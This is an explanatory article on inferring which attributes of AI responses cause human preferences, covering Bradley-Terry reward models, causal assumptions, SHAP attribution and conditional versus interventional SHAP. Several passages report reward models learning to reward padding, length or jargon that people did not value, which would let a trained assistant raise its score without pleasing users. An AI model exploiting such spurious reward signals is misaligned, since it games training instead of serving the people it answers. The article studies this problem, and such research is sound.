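# Finding out which attributes of AI responses cause people to prefer them

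## What does it mean for an attribute to cause a preference?

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on people's choices between responses. The record of a choice shows which response won but not why, so researchers have to work out which attributes of the responses (length, correctness, tone, the use of lists) led people to choose them. Some measure the attributes in existing records, use a statistical model to predict the choices, and calculate how much each attribute contributed to each prediction with a technique such as SHAP. Others set the attributes at random, as in a conjoint experiment, and measure how the choices change.

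Suppose someone asks a chatbot "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?", an example question from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025). The chatbot offers two replies. One is a dozen-word sentence with three benefits: exercise helps the heart, builds muscle and lowers stress. The other is a hundred words long and explains seven benefits in a numbered list. The person picks the list. They may have wanted the four extra benefits, but they may also prefer almost any hundred-word answer to a dozen-word one, or like lists because they are easy to skim. We can't tell these explanations apart from one choice, or even from a thousand, if the longer answer is always the more complete one and always the one with the list.

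### From choices to scores

Preference data are large collections of such records, each containing a prompt, two or more responses, and a mark for the one someone preferred. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers pay annotators who follow long written instructions, or show ordinary users two answers side by side and log which one they pick. In some interfaces, people rate each response separately, and the developer later pairs the highest-rated response with a lower-rated one. More often, annotators grade the comparison itself, on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used eight grades, then reduced them to A or B for training. Lambert adds that the chosen response may not be good, because it was only preferred to the alternative shown and both may be wrong.

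A reward model turns these records into scores. It is usually a language model that developers have retrained to output a single number for a prompt and a response, and they use that number to train an assistant or to select among its outputs. The link between scores and choices is an old one from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

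Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person chooses A over B. Suppose the list scores 2 and the sentence scores 1. The gap is 1 and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 people in 100 choose the list. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, since it depends only on the gap.

To fit the reward model, developers adjust its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$ over all pairs. With the scores above, a person who chose the list adds 0.31 to the sum and a person who chose the sentence adds 1.31, so less probable choices affect the scores more. The formula has no separate terms for length, completeness or lists. Any feature of the text that helps the model score winners above losers will reduce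 the sum, whether or not it influenced the person's decision.

### Two questions about the same choice

To ask whether an attribute causes a preference is to ask how a person's choice would change if that attribute changed and everything else stayed the same. This is different from asking which attributes help predict the choice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, state the causal question in terms of potential outcomes. They write $L(x; y, y')$ for the choice a person would make if shown prompt $x$ with responses $y$ and $y'$, where 1 means the person would pick $y$ and 0 means they would pick $y'$. Each person has a potential choice for every pair of responses anyone could write, but the researcher observes at most a handful of these choices.

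For the exercise question, the effect of the list format on this person is

$$L(x;\, y_{\text{list}},\, y') - L(x;\, y_{\text{prose}},\, y')$$

where $y'$ is the short sentence and $y_{\text{prose}}$ gives the same seven benefits in the same number of words, as a paragraph. The person saw the list version, so the second term is missing. Researchers therefore estimate averages over many people. The average marginal component effect (AMCE), the usual target of a conjoint experiment, is an average of this sort. There is also no reason to expect the same effect for every prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the best degree of conciseness for a summary is higher than for a piece of creative writing, so trimming a response could help in one and hurt in the other.

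An attribute can predict people's choices very well without affecting them. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates such a case. A hidden variable raises both the quality of a response's content and its length, but the simulated people care only about content. Longer responses still win more often, so the reward fitted to these data gives them higher scores, and padding a response raises its score. Length keeps predicting which response wins in new pairs from the same source, but this prediction fails once a developer uses it to train an assistant to write longer responses.

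*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) makes the same distinction for texts that readers rate one at a time. The average rating from people who happened to read a text can differ from the average if everyone had been given it. In the paper's example, people who use hate speech are more likely to read it and more likely to rate it well, so its observed ratings are higher than they would be if everyone had been given it.

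### What a causal reading has to assume

Existing preference data can still answer the causal question under certain assumptions, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give a set that suffices.

Consistency means that the recorded choice is the one this person would make if shown this pair. It can fail when the record omits something that affects the choice. For example, Lambert mentions that users may think a model less intelligent when it replies too fast. If so, the same two texts might lead to different choices at different reply speeds.

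Unconfoundedness means that the texts people see are independent of how they would choose between them. Confounding occurs when a common cause of the attribute and the choice makes them associated even where the attribute has no effect. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar worry most about people who write their own prompts. For example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and are also the readers most inclined to like such answers. Pooling their choices with everyone else's makes jargon look more popular than it would if all users had seen the same responses.

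They tested a version of this problem on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which one part is labelled for helpfulness on ordinary requests and another for harmlessness on prompts meant to provoke harm. When the training data always paired the labeller's objective with the matching type of prompt, all three of their reward models scored just under 55% on the mismatched pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

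Randomly assigning texts to readers removes this kind of confounding, and Lin and colleagues note that many crowdsourced datasets already have random assignment. It lets us measure the effect of a whole text on its readers, but not the separate effects of the text's attributes, because every reader assigned the long, complete, numbered answer sees all three attributes together.

The positivity condition addresses this. Its plain form requires every combination of prompt and responses to have some chance of appearing in the data. That is unrealistic for exact texts, because a dataset holds a tiny share of the possible ones and often only one person has judged each pair. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply the condition to attributes instead, and call this latent positivity. If a set of attributes captures everything in the texts that affects people's scores, then it is enough for every combination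 of those attributes to have some chance of appearing, and old pairs can substitute for a new pair with the same attributes. If the set leaves out an attribute that matters, the analysis will attribute its effect to whichever listed attributes occur with it.

In the exercise example, latent positivity asks for answers that name seven benefits in a dozen words and answers that spend a hundred words on three. Answers that are both complete and succinct are rare, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe, and rarity does damage well before it becomes absence. Take two attributes whose differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The share of pairs in which one response is ahead on the first attribute and behind on the second is

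$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

When the correlation between two attributes is $\rho = 0$, half of all pairs have one response that scores higher on the first attribute and another that scores higher on the second. At $\rho = 0.9$, only about 14% do. We can learn how people trade one attribute against the other only from these pairs.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how correlation between attributes affects accuracy. They took responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and generated choices from a known rule that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters. As they raised the correlation between the two attributes in training from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs from the same source fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where the correlation was reversed, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. An ordinary held-out test would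 hardly have shown the problem. The correlation in the original UltraFeedback data is 0.63.

### People, datasets and reward models

So far "preference" has referred to three things that can differ: what people respond to, what a preference dataset records, and what a reward model rewards.

A dataset can miss something people care about because the responses in each pair never differ on it. If both responses in every pair express secular values, for example, people's choices can't show how they feel about traditional ones. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, call the attributes that do differ within pairs the dataset's measurable preferences. They compared PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets whose annotators were given the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mostly in style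 and in whether they engage with a topic such as abortion at all. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote sets of four deliberately diverse answers, which differ in what they recommend.

The people and the setting also differ between datasets. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes raise a response's predicted chance of winning on Reddit and on Arena, a public site where visitors vote between chatbots, but lower it in HH-RLHF. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares datasets with a strength score that is positive where the choices favour a trait. Politeness scores 0.15 in PRISM and 0.01 in Arena data, while bold and italic text scores 0.17 in a dataset called MultiPref and 0.01 in PRISM. Some preference data are labelled by language models instead of people. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) notes that UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mixture use models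 of roughly GPT-4's class, whereas HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 use human raters.

Attributes "need not be causal in order for models to learn them", as Movva and colleagues put it. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasis on sustainability lowers a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The annotators probably weren't objecting to sustainability itself, since three quarters of them place themselves at the political centre or left. After reading the examples, Movva and colleagues attributed the result to irrelevance, because the prompts had little to do with the environment. A reward model could still learn to give responses that emphasise sustainability a lower score everywhere, even when the question is about sustainability.

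Some of a reward model's preferences come from the pretrained model it starts from rather than from the preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of reward models on identical data with identical settings, starting one from Meta's Llama and the other from Google's Gemma. Each reward model then scored possible one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma version did, and words about relationships lower. On a dataset of about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 preferences or more, and with a third starting model, Qwen, even 100,000 did not close it.

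Bharadwaj and colleagues measured the same attributes at all three points. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people had chosen the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one response had a list, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. The researchers then had people and reward models judge new pairs written to differ mainly in one attribute. The reward models mostly agreed with people about lists, but disagreed with the human majority about jargon in more than half of the pairs. Across the five attributes in the study, the presence of an attribute correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. These figures are rough, since there were only 100 pairs per attribute, but noise alone is unlikely to explain the difference in sign. A mild preference in the training data seems to have become a strong one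 in the models.

### Properties, judgments and well-specified changes

Word count is a property of a text that two people can count and agree on, while helpfulness is a judgment about the text that depends on the prompt and the judge. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a recipe, which helps someone asking about cooking but is useless to someone asking about history.

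The two sorts of attribute are linked in people's evaluations. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 PRISM participants who first said how much they valued seven attributes, including helpfulness and factuality, and then rated responses on a 100-point scale. Length, which was not one of the seven, had the strongest association with the ratings, at 5.56 points per standard deviation. Participants also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. This makes "everything else stayed as it was" ambiguous. If length makes people prefer an answer partly by making it seem more informative, then holding perceived informativeness fixed removes part of length's effect.

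Judgments are also hard to replace with properties. Chen and colleagues tried using the similarity in meaning between a response and its prompt as a proxy for helpfulness. After they accounted for the other text features, this measure had almost no association with how helpful participants found the response.

How clearly we can define an attribute's effect depends on how clearly we specify the change to that attribute. Reber and colleagues observe that telling a language model to make a response "more helpful" yields different rewrites from telling it to do so by adding relevant information, so the two instructions measure different attributes. Length is ambiguous in the same way, even though it is easy to measure. A writer can lengthen the short exercise answer by adding benefits, by explaining the ones already there, or by padding, and a reader might like the extra benefits but dislike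 the padding. Bharadwaj and colleagues chose padding. Their sample answer grows from 10 words to 41 and still names the same three benefits, but it also becomes more technical, with "strengthens muscles" changed to "muscular fortification through resistance training".

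## What does SHAP compute, and what has it reported about preferences?

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) splits a model's prediction into contributions from its inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced it as a general tool. The calculation is the same whether the model predicts house prices or choices between chatbot answers.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

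The idea comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. Imagine that the players arrive one at a time, and credit each with the amount by which the winnings rise on arrival. That amount depends on who is already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order of arrival. In SHAP, the players are the features and the winnings are the model's prediction for one case. The value for feature $i$ is

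$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the full set of features and $S$ is any subset that leaves out $i$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The function $v(S)$ is the prediction we would expect if we knew only the features in $S$:

$$v(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

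If we know none of the case's features, $v$ is the model's average prediction over the dataset, and if we know all of them, it is the model's prediction for this case. The SHAP values add up to the difference between the two.

Suppose a model predicts the probability that an answer beats its rival from two facts: whether it uses a list and whether it is complete. Half of all answers use a list, half are complete, and the two features are independent, so all four combinations are equally common. The model's predictions are:

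| | No list | List |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Complete | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The average prediction is 0.60, and the prediction for a complete answer with a list is 0.90. SHAP assigns part of this 0.30 difference to the list and the rest to completeness. If we learn about the list first, the expected prediction rises to 0.70 (the average of 0.50 and 0.90), so we credit the list with 0.10 and completeness with the remaining 0.20. If we learn about completeness first, the expected prediction rises to 0.75, so we credit each feature with 0.15. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.125 for the list and 0.175 for completeness.

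Neither number is the effect of adding a list, even on the model's prediction. Adding a list raises that prediction by 0.10 for an incomplete answer and by 0.30 for a complete one. The SHAP value is smaller than the average of these two increases because it compares the answer with a typical answer, which may already have a list, rather than with the same answer without a list.

The comparison with a typical case is easiest to see in a linear model. Lundberg and Lee show that, with independent features, the SHAP value is then the feature's weight times its distance from the average:

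$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - E[x_i])$$

Suppose a list always adds 0.20 to the prediction. If half of answers have a list, the SHAP value is +0.10 for an answer with one and −0.10 for an answer without. If 90% of answers have a list, the values become +0.02 and −0.18, and their average size drops from 0.10 to 0.036, even though adding a list still changes the prediction by 0.20. So an attribute with the same effect on the prediction in two datasets can look important in one and unimportant in the other because of how much it varies in each.

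Lundberg and Lee argue for this way of dividing credit by proving that it is the only additive one with three properties. The values must sum to the prediction, an absent feature must get no credit, and a feature's value must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. These properties concern how the explanation relates to the model, and they don't require the model to reflect how the choices were made. The example also assumed independent features. When features are correlated, different versions of SHAP can give different answers.

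### From scored responses to a ranking

To study preferences with SHAP, researchers choose a list of attributes and score every response on each one by counting words, running a classifier, or asking people or a language model for ratings. They then train a model, often an ensemble of decision trees, to predict from the scores which response a person chose, and compute a SHAP value for every attribute in every comparison. The number of subsets in the formula doubles with each added attribute, reaching 4,096 for twelve attributes. TreeExplainer, introduced in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), makes the calculation practical for tree models.

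To get from single comparisons to a ranking, they average the absolute values over all $N$ comparisons:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} |\phi_{nj}|$$

Without the absolute value, positive and negative values would cancel, as they do exactly in the linear example. But a ranking by absolute values shows only how much an attribute moves the predictions, so researchers have to look at the individual values to see the direction.

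When people choose between two responses, each attribute has two scores, one for each response. Hu, Chau and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values*, point out that ordinary SHAP would then give each attribute two values, which can disagree just because one response came before the other. Treating the scores separately also squares the number of subsets, so twelve attributes would need almost 17 million. They instead reveal or hide an attribute in both responses together, so that it gets one value, and swapping the responses only flips the sign.

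They also distinguish explaining a choice from explaining a score. A score puts all responses in a single order, so it cannot represent the preferences of someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Bradley-Terry model also rules out such cycles, so an explanation of its scores will miss whatever causes the cycles.

A simpler approach is to subtract one response's scores from the other's before training. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) did this for short stories and included every pair in both orders so that order carried no information. However, subtraction gives the model the same input for a 50-word difference whether the shorter text has 50 words or 500.

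### An early attempt without SHAP

Before this pipeline became common, *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) examined what drives preferences between summaries. It used 5,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts from a dataset that OpenAI had released with human judgments. GPT-4 labelled attributes such as whether a summary was fluent, contained invented facts and kept the purpose of the original post. Simple algorithms measured length, overlap with the source and word choice.

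They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to estimate a strength for each quality. Whenever people preferred one summary to another, each of its qualities was counted as winning against each quality of the other summary, excluding any the two shared. Keeping the post's purpose ranked first, with a strength of 0.0742, followed by being unambiguous, matching the post's style and being fluent. Containing many invented facts ranked last, at 0.0067. Under the model, keeping the purpose would win about 92% of comparisons with containing many invented facts. Having no invented facts ranked only seventh.

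The scoring rule credits any quality that tends to appear in winning responses, whether or not it caused the win. If clear summaries tend to win and also tend to be long, length gets credit for wins that were due to clarity. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule relies on a strong assumption. They checked the method by adding random, meaningless qualities, and none of them ranked near the top or bottom. This suggests that the method can handle pure noise, but a quality that has no effect and still correlates with one that does is a harder case. Qualities did correlate in their data, where short summaries tended to cover little of the source, and fluent ones tended to stay on topic and avoid invented facts.

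### Twelve attributes of a rationale

*Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) applied the full SHAP pipeline to rationales, the step-by-step explanations that language models give for their answers. It used twelve attributes collected from earlier research: faithfulness, hallucination, repetition, informativeness, plausibility, self-consistency, source consistency, grammar, arithmetic accuracy, conciseness, completeness and correctness. Plausibility means that a rationale sounds right, whether or not it is true.

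The choices covered 1,367 questions about mathematics and logic, which GPT-4o selected from the public voting site Chatbot Arena, and 80 questions from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. Li and colleagues tried automatic metrics for the attributes but found the metrics noisy and too sensitive to a rationale's format. They instead used three language models as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OLMo 32B), and the paper's three first authors scored a random sample by hand. For each dataset and each source of scores, the team used SHAP to explain a LightGBM model (a fast ensemble of decision trees) that predicted people's choices.

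Li and colleagues name correctness, plausibility and completeness as the top predictors. Correctness has the best claim, because it is among the five most influential attributes in all eight combinations of dataset and scorer. Completeness is there in seven. Plausibility is there in all four Chatbot Arena analyses, but on MT-Bench only when GPT-4o did the scoring. Informativeness actually makes the top five more often than plausibility, in seven of the eight, but its direction isn't stable. Neither is that of conciseness:

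| Source of scores | Informativeness, Chatbot Arena | Conciseness, Chatbot Arena | Informativeness, MT-Bench | Conciseness, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3rd, positive | not in top five | 5th, negative | 4th, negative |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4th, positive | 5th, negative | 3rd, positive | 4th, positive |
| OLMo 32B | 2nd, positive | 5th, positive | 5th, negative | 4th, positive |
| Three authors | not in top five | not in top five | 3rd, positive | not in top five |

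On Chatbot Arena, people seem to prefer less concise rationales when Gemini scores conciseness and more concise ones when OLMo does. Both analyses use the same questions and votes and differ only in the attribute scores, so we can't take the direction of a reported preference as a fact about what voters like. Perhaps Gemini gives thorough answers low conciseness scores, so a low score indicates thoroughness. Some of the reversals may also be due to chance, particularly on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions.

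The scoring prompt may add to the problem. Each judge rated all twelve attributes in a single reply, with instructions that the top score always means best, even for hallucination and repetition. A judge with a good overall impression of a rationale could easily give it higher scores on every attribute.

An example in the appendix shows how hard it can be to infer the reason for a preference from such scores. In an algebra problem, the chosen rationale contained an error and reached the wrong answer, while the rejected one only restated the question. GPT-4o gave the chosen rationale 1.0 on all twelve attributes, including correctness. It gave the rejected one 1.0 on six attributes and between 0 and 0.2 on the other six: correctness, arithmetic accuracy, completeness, informativeness, faithfulness and plausibility. Any of those six could explain the choice equally well. The voter may have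 thought the wrong answer was right, or may simply have wanted an attempt at the problem, but the vote counts as a preference for correctness in the data either way.

The appendix shows the sizes of the SHAP values in charts but doesn't give the numbers, and it has no table of correlations between the attributes. Li and colleagues also don't report how well their LightGBM models predict choices. This matters because SHAP divides a model's predictions among the attributes whether or not those predictions are accurate.

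Li and colleagues call the top attributes "predictors" of preference in their results, but write in their conclusion that human choices are "strongly driven by" them. The study supports the weaker wording, because it compares responses that differed in many ways at once and never changes a rationale's correctness or completeness to see whether the vote changes. This matters in practice because they suggest using attribute scores to train models for several qualities at once. If a score only predicts votes, training could raise it without pleasing voters, as with length in the simulation described earlier.

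They list as limitations the reliability of language-model judges, the focus on mathematics and logic, and their own role as annotators. They recommend using several judges and reporting each one's results, because the changes of sign would not have been visible otherwise.

### Explaining a reward model

SHAP can also explain a reward model directly. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models as reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, then gave them four extra inputs: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how similar its meaning was to the prompt's. ROC-AUC measures how well a model's scores separate chosen from rejected responses, and guessing would give 0.5. With all four inputs, the best model's ROC-AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.84. When each input was added alone, toxicity raised it to 0.80, similarity to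 0.79, length to 0.77 and refusal to 0.76.

These gains show which inputs help prediction, but they aren't SHAP values. Oprea and Bâra report SHAP values only for individual words. In one conversation, a user says they feel much better when drunk. The chosen reply suggests deep breaths or mindfulness, while in the rejected reply the assistant says it is glad the user is enjoying alcohol. In the chosen reply, "alcohol" has a SHAP value of +0.72 and "mindfulness" has +0.29. In the rejected reply, "alcohol" has only +0.14 and "drink" has −0.14.

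Oprea and Bâra conclude that the model responds to context and supportive framing more than to isolated keywords. The different values for "alcohol" fit the claim about context, because the word contributes more in one reply than in the other. The claim about supportive framing is their interpretation of a few examples, and they did not test it with SHAP.

SHAP explains the trained model's scores, not the annotators' choices. An annotator who chose the reply about breathing may have wanted safer advice, or more advice, or may have disliked the other reply's cheerfulness. The word values can't distinguish these motives, because they describe how the model's score depends on its input. In about one pair in six, even the best model gives the higher score to the response that the annotator rejected, and SHAP then explains a ranking opposite to the annotator's. The LightGBM models in the rationale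 study have the same limitation, though their inputs are attributes that a person might have reason to care about.

The raw data give another reason for caution. Chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and refusal rates are 72–73% in both groups. A rate that high suggests that the refusal indicator also catches many responses that aren't refusals. Each feature is only weakly associated with choice on its own, so Oprea and Bâra attribute the improvement to combinations of features. They propose using causal inference in future work to separate the factors behind preference.

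In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) used SHAP to find out when a reward model agrees with people. They trained 25 copies of the reward model on subsets of a dataset, leaving each comparison out of five subsets. For each comparison, they averaged the probability that the copies assigned to the person's choice, once over the copies trained on that comparison and once over the five that weren't. They then trained a small neural network to predict these averages from differences in 84 response features and information about the users and conversations, and used SHAP to divide each prediction among these inputs.

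They ran this on PRISM and Community Alignment. The reward models did best when people had chosen a response that complied with the request over one that did not, and much worse when people had chosen a refusal. The reward models also favoured longer and more complex responses. When people had chosen the simpler response, the reward models tended to get the comparison right only if it had been in their training data. In PRISM, the most important input was which language model had written each response. Measures of sycophancy mattered little overall.

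Verhoeven and colleagues report that their explanatory network accounts for 52% of the variation in performance on new comparisons in PRISM and 38% in Community Alignment. The listed features therefore leave much of what the reward models do unexplained. They describe their results as associations, not causal estimates of how the reward models work.

### What SHAP is good for

Models that allow for curves and interactions can fit preferences better than a weighted sum of attributes, and SHAP can explain these models. Among the Reddit summaries, for example, strength rose from 0.0139 for the shortest to 0.0320 for long ones, but only to 0.0335 for the longest, so extra length stopped helping much and a curve might be needed. Marco and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 101 readers of short stories, and random forests (another tree method) predicted the readers' preferences better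 than logistic regression did. They summarised the forests with a different importance measure, which doesn't show whether a feature makes readers like a story more or less, so they compared the average features of favoured stories to work out what each group of readers liked.

SHAP also explains individual predictions, which a table of average importance can't do. A developer who finds that a reward model prefers a bad answer can see which inputs raised the answer's score, then edit those inputs and check whether the score falls. This is useful for debugging because the developer can rerun the model as often as needed. Researchers can't run the same check on human voters who have since left the site.

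The analysis can use choices that have already been collected, so testing another attribute requires only the scoring. That makes SHAP an easy way to find things worth investigating. In Community Alignment, for example, the reward models did unusually badly on new comparisons from users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues looked for differences in English proficiency and conversation topics and found none. But almost all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. The SHAP values had pointed to education, but the cause could equally be something about how the second wave was run.

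## Why do correlated attributes defeat a causal reading of SHAP?

SHAP repeatedly hides some attributes of a response and computes what the model would predict from the rest. If the attributes are correlated, the result depends on how SHAP fills in the hidden values, and researchers have argued about the right way to do this since at least 2019. Some methods can give an attribute undeserved credit, but even the best one only shows how the model uses its inputs. If the model relies on an attribute that doesn't cause people's choices, SHAP will still credit that attribute.

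A small example shows both problems. Suppose people rate responses only on completeness, so padding a response makes it longer but leaves its rating unchanged. Complete responses also tend to be long, and the correlation between completeness $C$ and length $L$ is 0.8. We standardise both attributes to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, assume they follow a normal distribution, and choose the rating scale so that a response's rating is $C$. We want to explain the rating of a response that is one standard deviation above average on both attributes, so $C = L = 1$ and the rating is 1.

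### Two ways to hide an attribute

A model that has learned the true rule predicts $C$ whatever the length. The two versions of SHAP calculate its expected prediction differently when an attribute is hidden.

Conditional SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's original definition, averages the predictions over responses that match ours on the known attributes. If we know only that $L = 1$, we average over responses of that length, whose completeness averages 0.8. Interventional SHAP, which some papers call marginal SHAP, keeps the known attributes at our response's values and draws the hidden ones from the whole dataset. In the same example, we combine $L = 1$ with the completeness of every response in the dataset, which averages 0.

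| What we know | Expected prediction, conditional | Expected prediction, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attribute | 0 | 0 |
| Completeness only | 1 | 1 |
| Length only | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Averaging over the two orders gives, for conditional SHAP,

$$\phi_C = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-0) + (1-0.8)\big] = 0.6, \qquad \phi_L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.8-0) + (1-1)\big] = 0.4$$

and for interventional SHAP,

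$$\phi_C = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-0) + (1-0)\big] = 1, \qquad \phi_L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0-0) + (1-1)\big] = 0$$

So conditional SHAP gives length 40% of the credit for a prediction that doesn't use length at all. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, derives the general formula for a linear model with two standardised features. If the model gives them weights $\beta_C$ and $\beta_L$ and their correlation is $\rho$, the conditional value for length is

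$$\phi_L = \beta_L L + \frac{\rho}{2}\big(\beta_C L - \beta_L C\big)$$

When $\beta_L = 0$, the term $\rho\,\beta_C L/2$ still remains, and it equals 0.4 here. An attribute that has no effect on the model's output therefore gets credit in proportion to its correlation with one that does.

The credit also depends on how many correlated attributes the researcher lists. Kumar and colleagues (2020) work out what happens when a dataset gains an exact duplicate of a feature (*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*). Suppose we measure length twice, in words and in characters, and the two measures always agree. Completeness now comes first in only a third of the orders, where it adds 1. In the rest, it follows at least one measure of length and adds 0.2, so its share falls from 0.60 to 0.47. Each measure of length gets 0.27. Together they now get more credit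 than completeness, although the model and the ratings haven't changed. Preference researchers often list near-duplicates. For example, the twelve attributes in Li and colleagues' study of rationales include both correctness and arithmetic accuracy, and both completeness and informativeness.

### The dispute over which version to use

Conditional expectations are hard to calculate, so Lundberg and Lee's software treated the features as independent, which in effect gave the interventional version. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that this version is the right one and that the theory was wrong to call for conditional expectations. A model's inputs cause its output, so to find the effect of one input, we have to set it and leave the others unchanged. Conditioning on a response's length doesn't do this, because it also changes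 how complete we expect the response to be. The paper's simplest example has two binary features that always match and a model that uses only one of them. Conditional SHAP splits the credit equally, while interventional SHAP gives all of it to the feature that the model uses.

They also compared the two versions on linear models, taking a feature's true contribution to be its weight times its distance from the average. Interventional SHAP came closer to this benchmark, but it computes exactly that formula for a linear model, so the result was almost guaranteed. The case for interventional SHAP therefore has to rest on the argument about causes.

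Rozenfeld reaches the same conclusion by asking which causal assumption could justify the conditional split. If completeness caused length, completeness should get all the credit. If length caused completeness, length should get 0.8 and completeness the remaining 0.2. The conditional values, 0.6 for completeness and 0.4 for length, are the averages of the credit each gets under these two assumptions. The assumptions can't both be true, and perhaps neither is, since a more capable language model might write answers that are both longer and more complete.

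Some researchers want SHAP to pick up indirect links like this. Kumar and colleagues mention redlining, where a lender relies on a proxy for a protected characteristic. If a lending model uses neighbourhood but not race, conditional SHAP would still give race some of the credit, which an auditor could find useful.

The main objection to interventional SHAP is that it queries the model on combinations of attributes that rarely or never occur. In our example, it pairs the response's length with completeness scores from the whole dataset. Only about 5% of real responses of this length have a completeness below −0.4 or above 2, but 37% of the artificial combinations do. This does no harm here because our model has learned the true rule, which also holds for these cases. A tree ensemble or neural network will have been trained on few or no such responses, so its predictions for them may be arbitrary,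 but interventional SHAP still counts them.

People can also exploit this weakness. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes earlier work in which researchers built models that relied entirely on a sensitive feature, such as racial background, for realistic inputs. The researchers got SHAP to give that feature no credit by changing how the models behaved on unrealistic inputs. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22".

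Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap, which sets the known features as interventional SHAP does but discards combinations outside the region where real data lie. The explanation then doesn't depend on the model's behaviour on impossible inputs, but it again depends partly on the correlation between features. Suppose we discard every combination in our example whose completeness is more than 1.2 away from the value we would expect from its length. For a response with $L = 1$, this keeps completeness scores between −0.4 and 2, which average about 0.5. Length then gets a credit of 0.25, which is lower than under conditional SHAP but still too high.

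Researchers haven't settled on a default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of software such as TreeSHAP, which explains tree models, default to the interventional one. Ease of understanding doesn't settle the choice either, because the variant that analysts rated clearest in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) draws every hidden feature separately, which produces even more impossible combinations of feature values.

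In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) recommend interventional SHAP for debugging a model and conditional SHAP for learning what we can infer about the prediction from an attribute in data like these. They ask researchers to state which version they used, because a Shapley value reported without that information is "an underdetermined quantity". The interventional version is the better starting point for finding out which attributes a preference model uses, since it assigns zero to any attribute the model ignores. Its results are less trustworthy when the attributes are so strongly correlated that most of the combinations it evaluates are artificial.

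### When the model is wrong about people

So far the example has assumed that the model uses the true rule. In practice, researchers have to fit a model to whatever attributes they thought of and managed to score. Janzing and colleagues say that their causal argument covers only a model's inputs and output, not causes in the outside world. Two small changes to the example show why this limit matters.

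First, suppose nobody scored completeness, and we predict ratings from length alone. The best linear prediction gives length a weight of

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(L, C)}{\text{Var}(L)} = \frac{0.8}{1} = 0.8$$

For our response, length gets a SHAP value of 0.8. With only one feature, the conditional and interventional versions agree, and both correctly describe the model, which raises its prediction by 0.8 for each standard deviation of length. But if we padded the response to make it one standard deviation longer, people's ratings wouldn't change.

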